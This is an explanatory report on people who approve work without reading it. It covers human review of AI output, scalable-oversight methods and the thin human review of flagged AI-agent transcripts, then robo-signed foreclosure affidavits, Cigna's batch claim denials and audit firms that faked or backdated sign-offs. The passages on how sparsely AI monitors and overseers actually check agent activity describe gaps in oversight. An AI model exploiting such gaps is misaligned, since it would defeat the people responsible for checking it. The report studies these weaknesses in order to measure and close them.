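# What outsourced-work fraud shows about people who approve AI output without reading it

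## What a sign-off promises and how unread approval can be measured

Unread approval means vouching for work without reading it. Long before AI produced any of the work, people put their names to foreclosure affidavits, audits, student essays and medical papers that others had written, often without reading them. The habit matters more now because many plans for keeping AI systems safe and accurate assume that a person reads a model's output before approving it.

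In a small case from June 2026, the office of Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican member of the US House of Representatives, filed an amendment to the annual defence bill along with a summary. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that one of her staffers had copied a chatbot's answer into the public record with its time-stamp still in place. After the time-stamp came the words "Claude responded", referring to Anthropic's chatbot. According to The New Republic, the text appeared on the House Rules Committee's website and was later revised. *House Republican Pressed on Accusations She Used AI* (Griffing, 2026) quotes Luna's reply that her staff had used AI to check the summary's spelling and grammar, not to write the amendment, and that she had told them to be more thorough. Anyone who read the summary through before filing it would very probably have seen the stray words.

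### The two claims in a signature

A sign-off is a recorded act, such as a signature, click, byline or grade, by which a person vouches for a piece of work. It tells others that somebody inspected the work closely enough that they could have noticed an error, and that somebody will answer for it. In *'Like drinking from a firehose'*, Tate and Yang say organisations expect the experts who review AI output to correct errors, remove invented statements, improve the quality, and then provide "accountability and final endorsement". A person has to provide that accountability and endorsement because the law treats the software as property, which cannot owe anyone a duty.

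A person can be responsible for a document that has not been inspected. Wingate (2025), a federal judge in Mississippi, explained in a letter to the courts' administrative office how his chambers had issued a faulty order that July. A law clerk had drafted it with Perplexity, an AI search tool, and chambers posted the early draft without the usual several rounds of review. The judge still accepted that it was his job "to ensure the veracity of all cases cited". The order stood for three days before a corrected version replaced it.

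Ideally the second claim leads to the first, since people who expect to answer for a decision have a reason to check it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues in which people who felt accountable verified more and showed less automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion instead of checking for oneself. But accountability doesn't give reviewers more time, and industry panellists told Tate and Yang that overloaded reviewers sometimes "let it go".

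There is also a reasonable case for not reading. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) calculates when checking an AI draft is worth the time. In his example, a defect takes five minutes to find on average and ten to repair, while a missed one causes ten hours of work later. Checking then saves time only if more than about 0.85% of drafts are defective. Below that rate, it makes sense to approve drafts unread. This justifies skipping the check, but hardly justifies a signature that tells others it was done. And to be 95% confident that the defect rate is that low, somebody must first check 352 drafts and find no defects.

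### Where scalable oversight needs a reader

Scalable oversight methods are meant to let people supervise AI systems whose work is too long or too hard to check unaided. Bodkin and colleagues trace the term to Amodei and colleagues, who in 2016 posed the problem of using limited human oversight effectively in training. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues focused on systems that may outperform people at most of the relevant skills. In debate, one of the proposed methods, AI systems argue for and against a claim and a human judge decides who argued better. Recursive reward modelling uses a chain of learned evaluators with human judgement at the end. Process supervision scores the intermediate steps of reasoning instead of only the result. As *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) observes, these methods shift the burden of evaluation in different ways. None of them removes it. If a judge picks the winner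 of a debate without reading the arguments, the verdict amounts to a coin toss, and if such verdicts serve as training data, the next model is trained on them.

Reading does not guarantee success either. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies in which human judges worked with structured assistance. Participants in the second study were more committed and could search the internet freely to check the model's claims. In both studies, the assisted judges did no better overall than people who simply consulted the model.

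Bodkin and colleagues argue that the amount of material may overwhelm reviewers before its difficulty does. Anthropic's own reports support this. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, calculate from them that the company's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of AI-agent activity a week, of which people review about 50. Only one or two in every thousand transcripts are flagged, so people review about one transcript in a million, or fewer. Nobody signs off on the rest individually, so in that respect this is not unread approval. But anyone who vouches for how the agents behaved is vouching for a record of which people have read almost none.

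### Not written, not read, or read and missed

When a signed document turns out to be wrong, the signer may not have written it, may not have read it, or may have read it and missed the error. Not having written it is usually no fault, since judges sign what their clerks draft. It becomes a fault when signing means claiming authorship, as it does for a student's essay. If the signer didn't read the document, the sign-off is false, even if the work is good. If the signer read it and missed the error, the sign-off was honest but protected no one, and more time or better tools would help more than a lecture on diligence.

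Medicine has good evidence that careful people miss things. *For the record*, a review of software that turns clinical speech into notes, cites a study in which human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Omissions are especially hard to catch, because the reader has to notice what is not on the page.

Fraud investigations tend to establish who wrote a document and go no further. A recent example comes from Kingsland, a Georgia city of about 20,000 people. Transformer's *Rewrite this as a new ordinance* (2026) draws on all 1,974 of city manager Lee Spell's ChatGPT sessions, which he handed over in response to a public records request. In December 2025 Spell took data centre rules that another Georgia county was considering and asked the chatbot to rewrite them for Kingsland, which it did in under a minute. Less than three months later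 the council passed the ordinance 3–0. It contained errors, and the council later rescinded it. *Georgia city manager used ChatGPT to draft a data center ordinance* (Downing, 2026) reports that the text referred to a zoning district the city apparently does not have, and that the city's water superintendent did not recognise one of the fees and called another a mistake.

There is little dispute about who wrote the ordinances, but it is unclear whether anybody read them. Spell told the reporter that every ordinance receives human review, and that the city uses ChatGPT's text as written when it needs no editing. AI Governance Institute's *ChatGPT Wrote Kingsland's Laws. No One Was Told* (2026) counters that some sessions lasted only three minutes before the text went onto the council's agenda. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the length of a session measures only the time someone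 spent with the chatbot. Spell or a council member could have read the draft on paper at any point before the vote. The errors do not show that nobody read the text either, since a person can read a list of water fees carefully without knowing that one of them is wrong.

Most of the older cases have the same gap, because writing leaves drafts, invoices, payments and chat logs, while reading leaves almost no record. Investigators can show that a signer did not read the text when the signer admits it, when there was too little time to read, or when the text contains something no reader would have let stand. Wingate's letter is an admission, at least about the review his chambers skipped. Luna's summary comes close to being an example of the third kind of evidence.

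### Why the approval rate is poor evidence

Most organisations that depend on reviewers have an approval rate for each one, the share of all items that the reviewer accepts. This rate is nearly useless for telling who reads the work and who doesn't, because most work is sound. If 2% of items are defective, a perfect reader approves 98% of all items, a reader who catches half the defects approves 99%, and someone who never reads approves 100%. Someone who rejects every fiftieth item without looking also approves 98%, but catches only about 2% of the defects.

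The 2% figure is realistic. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites clinical summaries by language models that had invented content in 1.47% of cases and omissions in 3.45%. Errors at these rates can escape notice when summaries are read one at a time, but they add up across a busy hospital.

According to *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), an operator who never overrides a machine with a measured error rate above zero is not reviewing. That is nearly right, given enough items. At a 2% defect rate, even a perfect reader has a 13% chance of finding no defects in 100 items, and that chance falls below 5% only at 149 items. Over several hundred items, a perfect reader would almost certainly reject at least one. But an operator who read every item and could not recognise the defects would also approve them all. Several hundred approvals without a rejection therefore rule out effective review, but they do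 not show whether the operator read anything.

### What a planted error reveals

A better test is to plant known defects in the work and measure the reviewer's catch rate, which is the share of defective items that the reviewer rejects or corrects. Estimating how much the reviewer actually read then requires a simple mathematical model.

Let r be the share of items the reviewer inspects, d the chance that an inspecting reviewer notices the defect and rejects the item, and f the chance that the reviewer rejects an item without inspecting it. A planted error can end in rejection by two routes. Either the reviewer inspects the item and notices the defect, which has probability r·d, or the reviewer does not inspect it and rejects it anyway, which has probability (1 − r)·f. The two routes exclude each other, so the catch rate c is their sum:

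c = r·d + (1 − r)·f

and solving for r gives

r = (c − f) / (d − f)

provided that inspectors reject defective items more often than non-readers do.

If a reviewer catches 30% of planted errors and rejects 5% of unread items, the estimate of r, the share of items read, depends on d, the share of planted errors the reviewer notices when reading. If d is 1, r = 0.25/0.95, or 26%. If d is 0.8, r = 0.25/0.75, or 33%. At d = 0.5, r is 56%, and at d = 0.3 it is 100%. A 30% catch rate could therefore come from a reviewer who skips three items in four or from one who reads everything but misses most errors. Since d cannot exceed 1, the test gives only a minimum for r, here 26%. Sampling error could lower that minimum. If the 30% comes from 100 planted errors, the margin is about nine points either way, and the minimum could be as low as 17%.

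In practice f is often a guess, but a tester can eliminate it by also measuring g, the rate at which the reviewer rejects items known to be sound. Let e be the chance that a reviewer who inspects a sound item wrongly rejects it. A reviewer who does not look rejects sound and defective items at the same rate, f, so g = r·e + (1 − r)·f. Subtracting g from the catch rate c gives c − g = r·(d − e). Because d − e cannot exceed 1, r is at least c − g. For example, a reviewer who rejects 30% of planted errors and 4% of sound items has inspected at least 26% of the work.

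Finding d takes a second measurement, of people who have certainly read the item. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends something similar, a periodic test of how many planted faults the reviewer catches unaided. But people who know about a test probably look harder than they do in routine work, which makes d too high and the estimate of r too low.

The model also treats inspection as all or nothing, which it plainly is not. In Lijo's account, the chance of noticing a defect rises with checking time as 1 − e^(−V/κ), where V is the time spent checking and κ is the average time it takes to find a defect that is there. If κ is five minutes, a reviewer finds 18% of defects in one minute, 63% in five minutes and 86% in ten. A reviewer who spent a minute and three-quarters on every item would also catch about 30% of defects.

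Some reviewers may notice an error and approve it anyway. In the *Bias in the Loop* experiment, 2,784 people checked figures that an AI had extracted from companies' emissions reports. When they had to type in a correction for each figure they flagged, they flagged fewer figures and accepted more wrong ones. Some may have looked less closely, while others may have noticed errors but decided that correcting them wasn't worth the effort. A catch rate doesn't distinguish between the two. Participants who favoured automation also accepted wrong suggestions more often than sceptics did, which is an example of automation bias.

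The calculation is simpler when the reviewer edits the draft instead of accepting or rejecting it. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* describes an AI draft that recorded a splint and a dressing nobody had applied. Five of the six doctors who worked from the draft removed the false passage. Deleting one particular falsehood without reading it is almost impossible, so f is close to zero and those five had almost certainly read that part of the note. The sixth, the least experienced, may have skipped the passage or read it and believed it.

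### Surveys, clocks, logs and second checks

Planted errors need the cooperation of whoever runs the work, and most of the evidence about unread approval comes from elsewhere.

Surveys undercount unread approval wherever people could lose a job or a degree by admitting to it. They can also overcount it when they ask whether a person has *ever* signed something unread and somebody then treats the answer as a rate, since one lapse in a career counts the same as a daily habit. Questions about correcting work can mislead too, because people who don't read the work have no errors to report. *Ambient AI in primary care* surveyed British general practitioners, 141 of whom used software that listens to a consultation and writes the note. Of these, 44% said they found errors in 10–30% of the documentation. While 41% said they corrected nearly all of it, 16% said they corrected a tenth or less. The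 16% may have good software or may not be checking the notes.

A very fast approval is strong evidence that the reviewer didn't read the work, but a slow one doesn't show that they did, because the recorded time may include breaks. Tate and Yang estimate that a plausible 50-page report takes 15 to 30 minutes to generate and hours to review properly. A reviewer who approves such a report four minutes after it arrives hasn't read it, unless they had seen the text before. Counting the approvals that were too fast for reading therefore gives a minimum for the number of unread approvals. However, time per item is usually also used to measure productivity, which can make a less careful reviewer look like a better worker. Lijo imagines two analysts with the same AI draft of a brief that takes ninety minutes to write by hand. One checks it against the sources, fixes two wrong figures and finishes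 in 34 minutes, while the other reads it, likes it and finishes in six.

System logs give more detail but can also overstate how much was read. Someone can open an item without reading it, so the number of items opened is an upper limit on the number read, unless people read copies outside the system. A log entry that only records a completed review is even weaker evidence of reading. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses "fictional human oversight" for arrangements that keep the appearance of human control while losing its substance, and recommends examining whether reviewers were actually able to change outcomes.

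Re-performance, an independent second check of work that somebody has already signed off, measures the errors that got through. Lijo makes it his main instrument and wants it done blind, with the auditor applying the same check to assisted and unassisted work. It overstates unread approval if the investigator assumes that nobody looked at the surviving errors, because some reviewers looked and missed them. It also understates unread approval when the work happened to be sound, because there are no errors to find.

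The second checker's judgement matters too. The audit in the emergency-department study found six omissions in 50 AI drafts. Of the 36 notes that six doctors had written by hand for the same cases, 21 left out the same item, so at least some of the "omissions" were details a competent doctor does not bother to write down. A second checker can also be as careless as the first. *Flow-by-Flow* describes a filing with invented cases that neither the lawyer who submitted it nor the trial court caught. The trial court relied on those cases in an order that an appeal court later threw out.

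## Bank employees and insurance doctors who signed in seconds

In 2009 and 2010, lawyers defending American homeowners against foreclosure began asking the bank employees who signed the court papers what they did before signing. In 23 states, a lender usually goes through a court to take the home of a borrower who has stopped paying, and it can ask for summary judgment, a decision on the papers without a trial. The judge then relies on an affidavit, a statement sworn before a notary. The lender's servicer, the company that collects the mortgage payments, normally supplies it.

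According to *A Summary of the Foreclosure and Claims Process Reviews* (2012), by the inspector general of the US Department of Housing and Urban Development, these affidavits generally claimed that the signer had personally reviewed the borrower's account and personally knew the amounts due. The inspectors examined the five largest servicers of government-insured mortgages and concluded that employees at all five routinely signed without reviewing the records, a practice that became known as robo-signing.

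### What the signers did before signing

Jeffrey Stephan led the team that signed foreclosure documents at GMAC Mortgage. In a Florida case, *Deposition of Jeffrey Stephan* (2009), he estimated that his staff brought him 10,000 documents a month. Six months later, in a Maine case, *Oral deposition of Jeffrey D. Stephan* (2010), he estimated 6,000 to 8,000, or about 400 a day. He testified in Maine that he compared the principal, interest, late charges and escrow balance in each affidavit with GMAC's computer system, and looked at the borrower's name and his own authority to sign. He did not read the other paragraphs or check that the exhibits were attached, and he agreed that he did not know whether anything besides the due date and the balances was true.

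By that account, Stephan inspected part of each affidavit and swore to all of it. His Florida testimony was worse for GMAC. He agreed that he took the documents at face value because his team had checked them. He then explained that the team did not verify the information either and relied on the outside lawyers who had drawn up the documents.

Erica Johnson-Seck, a vice president at OneWest Bank, did less than Stephan by her own account. In *The Deposition of Erica A. Johnson-Seck* (2009), she said she did not read each document, spent "not more than 30 seconds" on it, and had shortened her signature to an E. She paid most attention to the notary's certificate and to which company she was signing for, since she had authority to sign for several.

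Beth Ann Cottrell, a supervisor at Chase Home Finance, left the checking to her staff. In *Deposition of Beth Ann Cottrell* (2010), she described her review as "more or less signing the document" unless an employee brought her a problem. Her affidavit said there was no genuine dispute about the facts. When asked how she knew, she said her staff would have told her if there were one. ProPublica, which collected the depositions, quotes her as saying she had "personal knowledge that my staff has personal knowledge".

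Cottrell's arrangement is a reasonable way to run an office. By her account, her specialists looked up the wording and the amounts, and managers everywhere rely on competent staff. But the affidavit stated that Cottrell herself knew the facts. If a specialist looked them up, the specialist should have sworn to them, because a homeowner's lawyer can usefully question only someone who has seen the records.

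It is harder to say who had checked the figures at OneWest. Data usually went from the bank's system to a law firm, where somebody, possibly a paralegal, filled in the affidavit. A contractor, Lender Processing Services, printed it, checked it and sent it to the bank's office in Texas. OneWest had once rechecked every affidavit of debt itself, but cut this to one in ten because it found few errors. Johnson-Seck, the only person who swore to the affidavit, then signed it without checking the figures, and a notary who had not seen her sign added a stamp. Some of the others may have checked carefully.

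### One minute per document

Dividing the time available by the number of documents gives the longest a signer can have spent on each, on average. Stephan's 10,000 documents a month, spread over 21 eight-hour days, come to

21 × 8 × 60 / 10,000 ≈ 1 minute each,

if he did nothing else. He also supervised 14 people, so the real figure was lower.

A practised person with the right screen already open could compare four balances and a name in a minute, but could not read the affidavit and its attachments in that time. An adult reads about a page of ordinary prose a minute. The affidavit that the homeowner's lawyer showed Cottrell was five pages long, and Stephan's affidavit in the Maine case had four exhibits, including the mortgage.

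Stephan testified that he spent five to ten minutes on each affidavit for summary judgment and checked the figures in every one. Spending five minutes on each of the 400 documents he signed a day would have taken more than 33 hours. But many of the 400 were deeds and other papers, so his testimony could still be true. If those took ten seconds each, he could have fitted about 85 five-minute affidavits, roughly a fifth of the 400, into an eight-hour day.

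The HUD Office of Inspector General's *Wells Fargo Bank Foreclosure and Claims Process Review* (2012) reports that some signers admitted signing as many as 600 documents a day. Its *Bank of America Corporation Foreclosure and Claims Process Review* (2012) cites the bank's own shipping logs for a manager who signed 67,908 documents in two years. According to Mortgage News Daily's *OIG Audit*, she estimated that she spent an hour and a half to two hours a day signing, and two to three minutes on each document. Those estimates can't both be right, because at two minutes each, her average of about 135 documents per working day would have taken four and a half hours.

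| Signer | Documents | Time assumed | Average time each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cottrell, Chase (average of eight managers) | 2,250 a month | Whole working day | 4½ minutes |
| Stephan, GMAC | 10,000 a month | Whole working day | 1 minute |
| Busiest signers, Wells Fargo | 600 a day | Whole working day | 48 seconds |
| Manager, Bank of America | 67,908 in two years | 1½ to 2 hours a day, her estimate | 40 to 53 seconds |
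| Johnson-Seck, OneWest | 750 a week | 10 minutes a day, her estimate | 4 seconds |

The whole-day figures are upper limits. The last two rows depend on the signers' own estimates, and the Bank of America logs were incomplete, so that manager may have signed more. Some months were also busier than the average. In July 2010 she signed 8,884 documents, which at two hours a day leaves about 17 seconds each. Credit Slips' *HUD Inspector General fills in some details on robo-signing and other abuses* (2012) includes a reader's quotation about another manager, who checked that her name was on the documents and then signed 100 of them in half an hour or less, or at most 18 seconds each.

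Cottrell's volume left her four and a half minutes per affidavit, which is enough time to check the figures, so it would not have raised suspicion by itself. Only her testimony showed that she wasn't reviewing most of what she signed. Document counts can identify only the fastest signers, and the same is true of looking for sign-offs seconds apart in audit software.

### What happened when Wells Fargo's staff began to read

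One manager at Wells Fargo told the inspectors that she wanted to prove her department was understaffed, so she and her team began a planned two-week study in which they read and verified affidavits before signing them. Within days the backlog was large enough for senior managers to notice, and they told her to go back to signing without reading.

This is her own account, but it fits the rest of the inspectors' evidence. Other signers and middle managers said that the bank's management knew about the practice. In March 2008 the bank cut the time for processing an affidavit from between five and seven days to one or two. Signers were told in an email that month to expect the documents at nine and finish by noon, and were encouraged to set aside 30 minutes a day. They often had more than 100 affidavits to sign in that time. They could meet these deadlines only if hardly anybody read the documents.

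The bank gave some employees the title "vice president of loan documentation" only so that they could sign. One had previously worked at a pizza restaurant and as a bank teller, and another on a factory production line. Most said they had no training for the task, so many would probably have missed errors even with time to read the affidavits.

Bank of America's quality control staff testified that they mainly checked that the name and title stamps were straight and legible. The bank also expected its document staff to process 49 affidavits an hour, or one every 73 seconds. The appraisals that mention this target cover printing, stapling and notarising, so it may not have applied to signers. Not everyone faced this kind of pressure. Stephan testified that his pay did not depend on volume.

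### How many foreclosures were wrong

The banks said that the paperwork was faulty but the foreclosures were justified. Carpenter (2010), in *“Robo-Signing” and Other Alleged Documentation Problems in Judicial and Nonjudicial Foreclosure Processes*, summarised the servicers' position as problems of process, not substance, and added that nobody yet knew whether homes had been wrongly taken. Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan Chase, was more definite, saying, "We're not evicting people who deserve to stay in their house," according to ProPublica.

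Some of the affidavits were wrong. American Banker's *Government Reports Detail Pressure on Foreclosure Workers* says that inspectors examined 36 Chase foreclosures and found documents supporting the amount owed in only four. In three of those four, the amount was inaccurate. At Bank of America, inspectors recalculated seven affidavits and found interest errors of $16 to $470, but the principal matched the bank's insurance claim every time. These samples are too small to give an error rate. A borrower who owes $470 less than the bank says may also still be a year behind on payments.

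The Maine case, *Federal National Mortgage Ass'n v. Bradbury* (Supreme Judicial Court of Maine, 2011), had a more serious defect. It concerned Nicolle Bradbury's home. The affidavit Stephan signed against her said that true copies of the loan papers were attached, but a dissenting judge pointed out that an agreement changing the loan's terms was missing. According to the affidavit, GMAC had transferred the mortgage to Fannie Mae, the government-backed company now suing Bradbury, a month before GMAC made that agreement as the lender. If that date was right, GMAC had no power to make the agreement. Stephan's check of the balances could not have caught this, but someone who read the exhibits alongside the loan file might have.

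Bank regulators tried to measure the harm through the Independent Foreclosure Review. In 2011 they ordered large servicers to hire outside consultants to check their foreclosures from 2009 and 2010 and identify borrowers who had lost money through the servicer's mistakes. In January 2013 the regulators ended the review early at most servicers and replaced it with cash payments to borrowers. They first reported that 4.2% of the completed files contained errors that called for compensation, and later raised the figure to 6.5%.

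The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, criticised the review in 2013. It found that the regulators had given the consultants overly broad guidance and done too little to make sure they judged similar files the same way. Many of the files also came from borrowers who had asked for a review, so they weren't a random sample. Both problems make 6.5% a poor estimate of the national error rate. The figure can also include errors such as excessive fees, so it doesn't measure how often people were wrongfully evicted.

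Counting legal defects instead of financial harm gives a much higher number. *Robo Signers* (Liddell and Liddell, 2013) cites an audit for the city of San Francisco that found apparent legal violations in 84% of foreclosures from 2009 to 2011. Most of those borrowers may still have been in default, since even homeowners' representatives rarely argued that their clients were up to date with their payments.

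Dimon's claim was nevertheless false as he stated it. In early 2011 his own bank admitted that it had wrongly foreclosed on more than a dozen military families. But most people who lost their homes probably were behind on their loans, which helps explain why the practice lasted. When the borrower has stopped paying, an unread affidavit usually leads to the same judgment as a careful one, and few homeowners had a lawyer who could find the exceptions.

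### What changed for the signers

Robo-signing became a national scandal because Bradbury's lawyer, Thomas Cox, questioned Stephan in a deposition and then shared it. According to Mother Jones' *Did GMAC Try to Bury Its Foreclosure Smoking Gun* (2010), Cox posted the deposition to a mailing list for consumer lawyers, and from there it reached a Florida lawyer's blog. Fannie Mae asked the court to keep the deposition from the public, but the court refused. In September 2010 GMAC suspended evictions in 23 states.

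A Florida court had sanctioned GMAC for the same practice in 2006, as the dissenting judge in Maine noted, but the practice continued. The Maine court ordered Fannie Mae to pay $23,779.36 of Bradbury's legal costs, or about three dollars for each of the 8,000 documents Stephan signed in a month. The state's highest court upheld that decision and called the affidavit an example of "a reprehensible practice".

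Some courts changed what signers had to attest to. From February 2010, Florida required foreclosure complaints to carry a sworn verification, with the suggested wording "I declare that I have read the foregoing". This was a weak remedy by itself, since Stephan had already sworn to things he did not know. New York went further in October 2010 and made the lenders' lawyers personally attest that their filings were accurate. Liddell and Liddell cite a legal newspaper's report from that December that foreclosures had plunged as lawyers adjusted to the rule. Some of the fall may have occurred because several large servicers had paused foreclosures that autumn to review their own procedures.

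*Mortgage mess redux* (Paltrow, 2011), a Reuters investigation published in July 2011, found that false mortgage filings had continued that year. By that spring, 14 servicers had signed agreements with federal regulators and said the filings had stopped by the end of 2010. Paltrow identified six known robo-signers who had each signed thousands of mortgage assignments in 2011, and more than 1,000 assignments that looked questionable. One of the six, Bryan Bly, had testified in 2010 that he signed as many as 5,000 a day, which allows under six seconds each in an eight-hour day. His employer also stamped his signature electronically on documents he never saw.

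The banks denied that they had filed false documents since the previous autumn, and Bly's employer said that signing large numbers of assignments was legal. The employer's reply is partly persuasive, because an assignment records who owns a mortgage, and signing one does not necessarily mean swearing to have reviewed the borrower's account. A high volume of signatures is therefore weaker evidence of false sign-offs for assignments than for affidavits. But Paltrow also found missing endorsements and papers that transferred mortgages years after the transfer should have happened, which suggests that fast signing was not the only problem.

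The $25 billion National Mortgage Settlement of 2012 set stricter rules for the five largest mortgage servicers. Signers had to base each affidavit on their own review and personal knowledge, and confirm that they had seen reliable evidence of the default and of the right to foreclose. The servicers had to set standards for signers' qualifications, train and supervise them, and have each signer certify in writing that they had received the training.

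An internal review group at each bank tested compliance by scoring samples of files against agreed measures. An independent monitor then had outside accountants repeat part of the work. Rechecking files this way can find a wrong balance or a missing notarisation, but it rarely reveals that someone signed a correct affidavit without reading it.

The same difficulty had come up the year before in New Jersey, where a court-appointed examiner decided that Bank of America's new procedures would ensure properly reviewed affidavits "if adhered to". At Wells Fargo, where training began only in October 2010, the inspectors doubted that even a signer who followed the new procedure would catch every error, because the procedure relied on a screen of compiled figures instead of the underlying account records.

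### Cigna's doctors and the PxDx system

Many US states require a doctor to review a claim before a health insurer rejects it on medical grounds. In March 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported how the insurer Cigna handled these reviews with a system called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". Software compared the test or treatment on a claim with the patient's diagnosis. If the pair was not on Cigna's list of accepted combinations, the software selected the claim for denial. A company doctor then signed off on the denials in batches without opening the patients' files.

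Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. If they had given each claim the one minute Stephan had, they would have needed 5,000 hours, or about 15 doctors working full time for the two months. A former Cigna doctor told the reporters that 50 denials took ten seconds.

These figures are stronger evidence of signing without reading than the foreclosure figures are. A minute might be enough to compare a few balances, but nobody can consider a patient's case in 1.2 seconds. The doctors also signed in batches, so they may not have looked at each claim for even that long.

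Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said PxDx was a simple sorting tool that did not use AI, covered common, inexpensive procedures, and helped pay doctors faster. It also said the review took place after treatment, so nobody went without care because of it.

Part of this defence is sound. If the rule only compares two codes, a doctor who studies them for ten minutes will reach the same answer. Reading helps only if the doctor opens the patient's record, which might contain a good reason for a test that the codes do not show. But checking for such reasons is why a doctor is required. A denial after treatment also leaves the patient with a bill. Cigna itself had estimated that only about 5% of patients would appeal, so most mistakes would go unchallenged, as with the foreclosures.

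Patients sued Cigna in federal court in California in 2023. In March 2025 the judge dismissed some of their claims and allowed others to proceed, including the argument that their insurance plans promised that a medical director would decide whether care was necessary. The judge did not rule on whether signing a batch of denials counts as deciding.

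## Auditors who signed for checks that were not done

A foreclosure affidavit or an insurance denial usually has one signer, and if that person does not read it, perhaps nobody will. When a firm audits a company's accounts, its auditors record each check in a document called a working paper, and up to four people sign for it before the firm publishes its opinion. Investors see only the opinion, so they rely on the signers having done what they signed for.

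The preparer carries out the check, for example by comparing recorded sales with a sample of invoices, and signs first. A more senior member of the team, often a manager, then reviews the paper. The engagement partner, who leads the audit and is responsible for it, reviews the team's work to judge whether the results support the conclusions. The firm cannot issue its opinion until an engagement quality reviewer, a partner who takes no part in the audit itself, gives approval. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Order Instituting Public Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2023) against the audit firm Marcum quotes the American standards for these sign-offs. The standards require that an experienced outsider be able to tell from the file alone who did each piece of work, who reviewed it, and on what dates.

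If three reviewers each caught half of the errors independently, only one error in eight would get past all of them. The calculation fails when they rely on one another. Marcum's inspectors repeatedly warned that audit teams relied too much on the quality reviewers to catch problems, and that the quality reviewers had too little time. The partner and the quality reviewer may each skim a file, trusting the other to read it. Similarly, in GMAC's foreclosure office, Stephan trusted his team and the team trusted the lawyers.

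### One employee signing as three people

Between January 2021 and June 2023, 369 clients of BF Borgers, a Colorado audit firm, made public filings that relied on its audits and quarterly reviews. The SEC (2024) found that at least 75% of those filings rested on work that did not meet auditing standards. The owner, Benjamin Borgers, had staff copy working papers from a client's previous audit, change the dates and pass them off as new. The papers recorded planning meetings, and reviews by Borgers and a quality reviewer, none of which took place.

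Hamilton & Associates Law Group's *SEC permanently bans BF Borgers and its owner Benjamin Borgers* describes how Borgers gave one employee at the firm usernames for the staff auditor, the engagement partner and the quality reviewer. That employee then signed off on each audit paper as all three, within seconds.

The conduct at BF Borgers was worse than approving work without reading it, because the supposed signers had not signed, and often there was no new work for them to read. Stephan, by contrast, signed his own name to documents that somebody had prepared for each case.

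The 75% figure counts filings and disclosures for which the firm never obtained a quality review, which alone made them non-compliant. King & Spalding's *SEC Ordered Permanent Suspensions and Civil Penalties of $14 Million* (2024) quotes the passage behind the figure, which puts the number at 1,625 or more. The figure doesn't show how many of these also relied on copied papers, whether the firm audited the remaining quarter properly, or whether the companies' accounts were wrong. Another auditor had to do the work to check the accounts, and many clients had to hire one.

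The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates the auditors of American public companies. According to Hamilton & Associates, its inspectors found deficiencies in all seven of the firm's audits that they examined in 2017, eight of nine in 2019, and all eleven in 2022. In 2021 they noted that one partner was responsible for 147 audits and one quality reviewer for 103. In a working year of 2,000 hours, the partner would have had less than 14 hours for each audit.

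Bloomberg Law's *BF Borgers Collapse Reveals Uncomfortable Truth About Accounting* (2024), by a former PCAOB official, says the firm still grew from 80 public-company clients in 2019 to 173 by January 2024, mostly smaller companies attracted by its low fees. A company that needs an auditor's signature to file its accounts may not check carefully how reliable that signature is. In May 2024 Borgers and his firm agreed to pay $14 million, without admitting or denying the findings, and the SEC permanently suspended both from practising before it as accountants.

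### Auditors who turned back their clocks

In a less extreme case, the audit software at Deloitte's Canadian firm let people choose the date of a sign-off, and even sign for a colleague, until November 2016. An update then removed both options and took the date from the user's computer. According to CPA Ontario's *Settlement Agreement* with the firm, some auditors responded by changing their computers' clocks.

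Deloitte identified 930 instances of backdating in at least 39 audits. CPA Ontario, the province's accounting body, found that at least 35 of its members had taken part, and that partners and quality reviewers were among those who changed their clocks. More than half of the backdating happened after the firm had issued its opinion and made the working paper appear to predate that opinion. Every member Deloitte identified had confirmed each year that they had read and understood the firm's code of conduct and would comply with it.

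Staff at Deloitte's national office had foreseen the trick before the update. They looked for a way to prevent or detect it and found none. They then considered telling auditors not to do it, but decided against this because a warning might spread the idea.

The *Order* (2021) from CPAB, Canada's audit regulator, explains what often led to the backdating. When a team prepared its file for archiving, someone would run a program that listed missing sign-offs and inconsistencies, such as a reviewer signing before the preparer. That person then told colleagues, including partners, to add the missing sign-offs and backdate them.

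The auditors said they only wanted the dates to match when they had done the work. Deloitte accepted this, concluding that they had "tried to do the right thing but in the wrong way". That may be true of some of them, who could have read a paper in March, forgotten to sign off, and noticed in May. But CPA Ontario's investigators found that many of the chosen dates did not match when auditors had completed the work. Auditors could also have fixed a late sign-off honestly by signing with the current date and adding a note, but some of those interviewed said they had wanted to avoid that inconvenience.

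Deloitte also relied on computer logs, arguing that the clocks had been wrong too briefly for anyone to have done substantial audit work. The logs went back six months at most, and some recorded changes lasting up to two hours. They also couldn't show whether the work had been done on time, because they recorded only how long a clock was wrong. An auditor who did hours of overdue work with the clock set correctly, then turned it back for a few seconds to sign, would leave the same log as one who had finished on time and turned the clock back only because they had forgotten to sign.

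One partner accounted for more than a quarter of the known cases. In CPA Ontario's *Settlement Agreement* with him, he admits to backdating 268 sign-offs himself. He backdated, or told others to backdate, 270 papers in all. On 182 of them, the sign-off date was changed from after the auditor's opinion to before it, and 161 of those came from a single audit. Deloitte concluded that the backdating had not compromised its audits, but it had not assessed the importance of the papers in 731 of the 930 instances across the firm.

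A log entry therefore proves that somebody clicked, but not that anyone read the paper. At BF Borgers it did not prove who had clicked, and at Deloitte it did not prove when. A missing entry does not prove that nobody read the paper, since some of Deloitte's unsigned papers may have been read carefully. Logs are more useful for detecting reviews that could not have happened as recorded, such as three people all reviewing the same paper within seconds.

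The practice mostly ended in March 2018, after a partner reported it and Deloitte stopped staff from changing their clocks, although at least one partner carried on until May. Two other partners had found out in early 2017 and told their own teams that it was unacceptable, but did not tell the firm's leaders. Deloitte later agreed to pay CPA Ontario a fine of C$900,000.

### How often ordinary auditors sign too early

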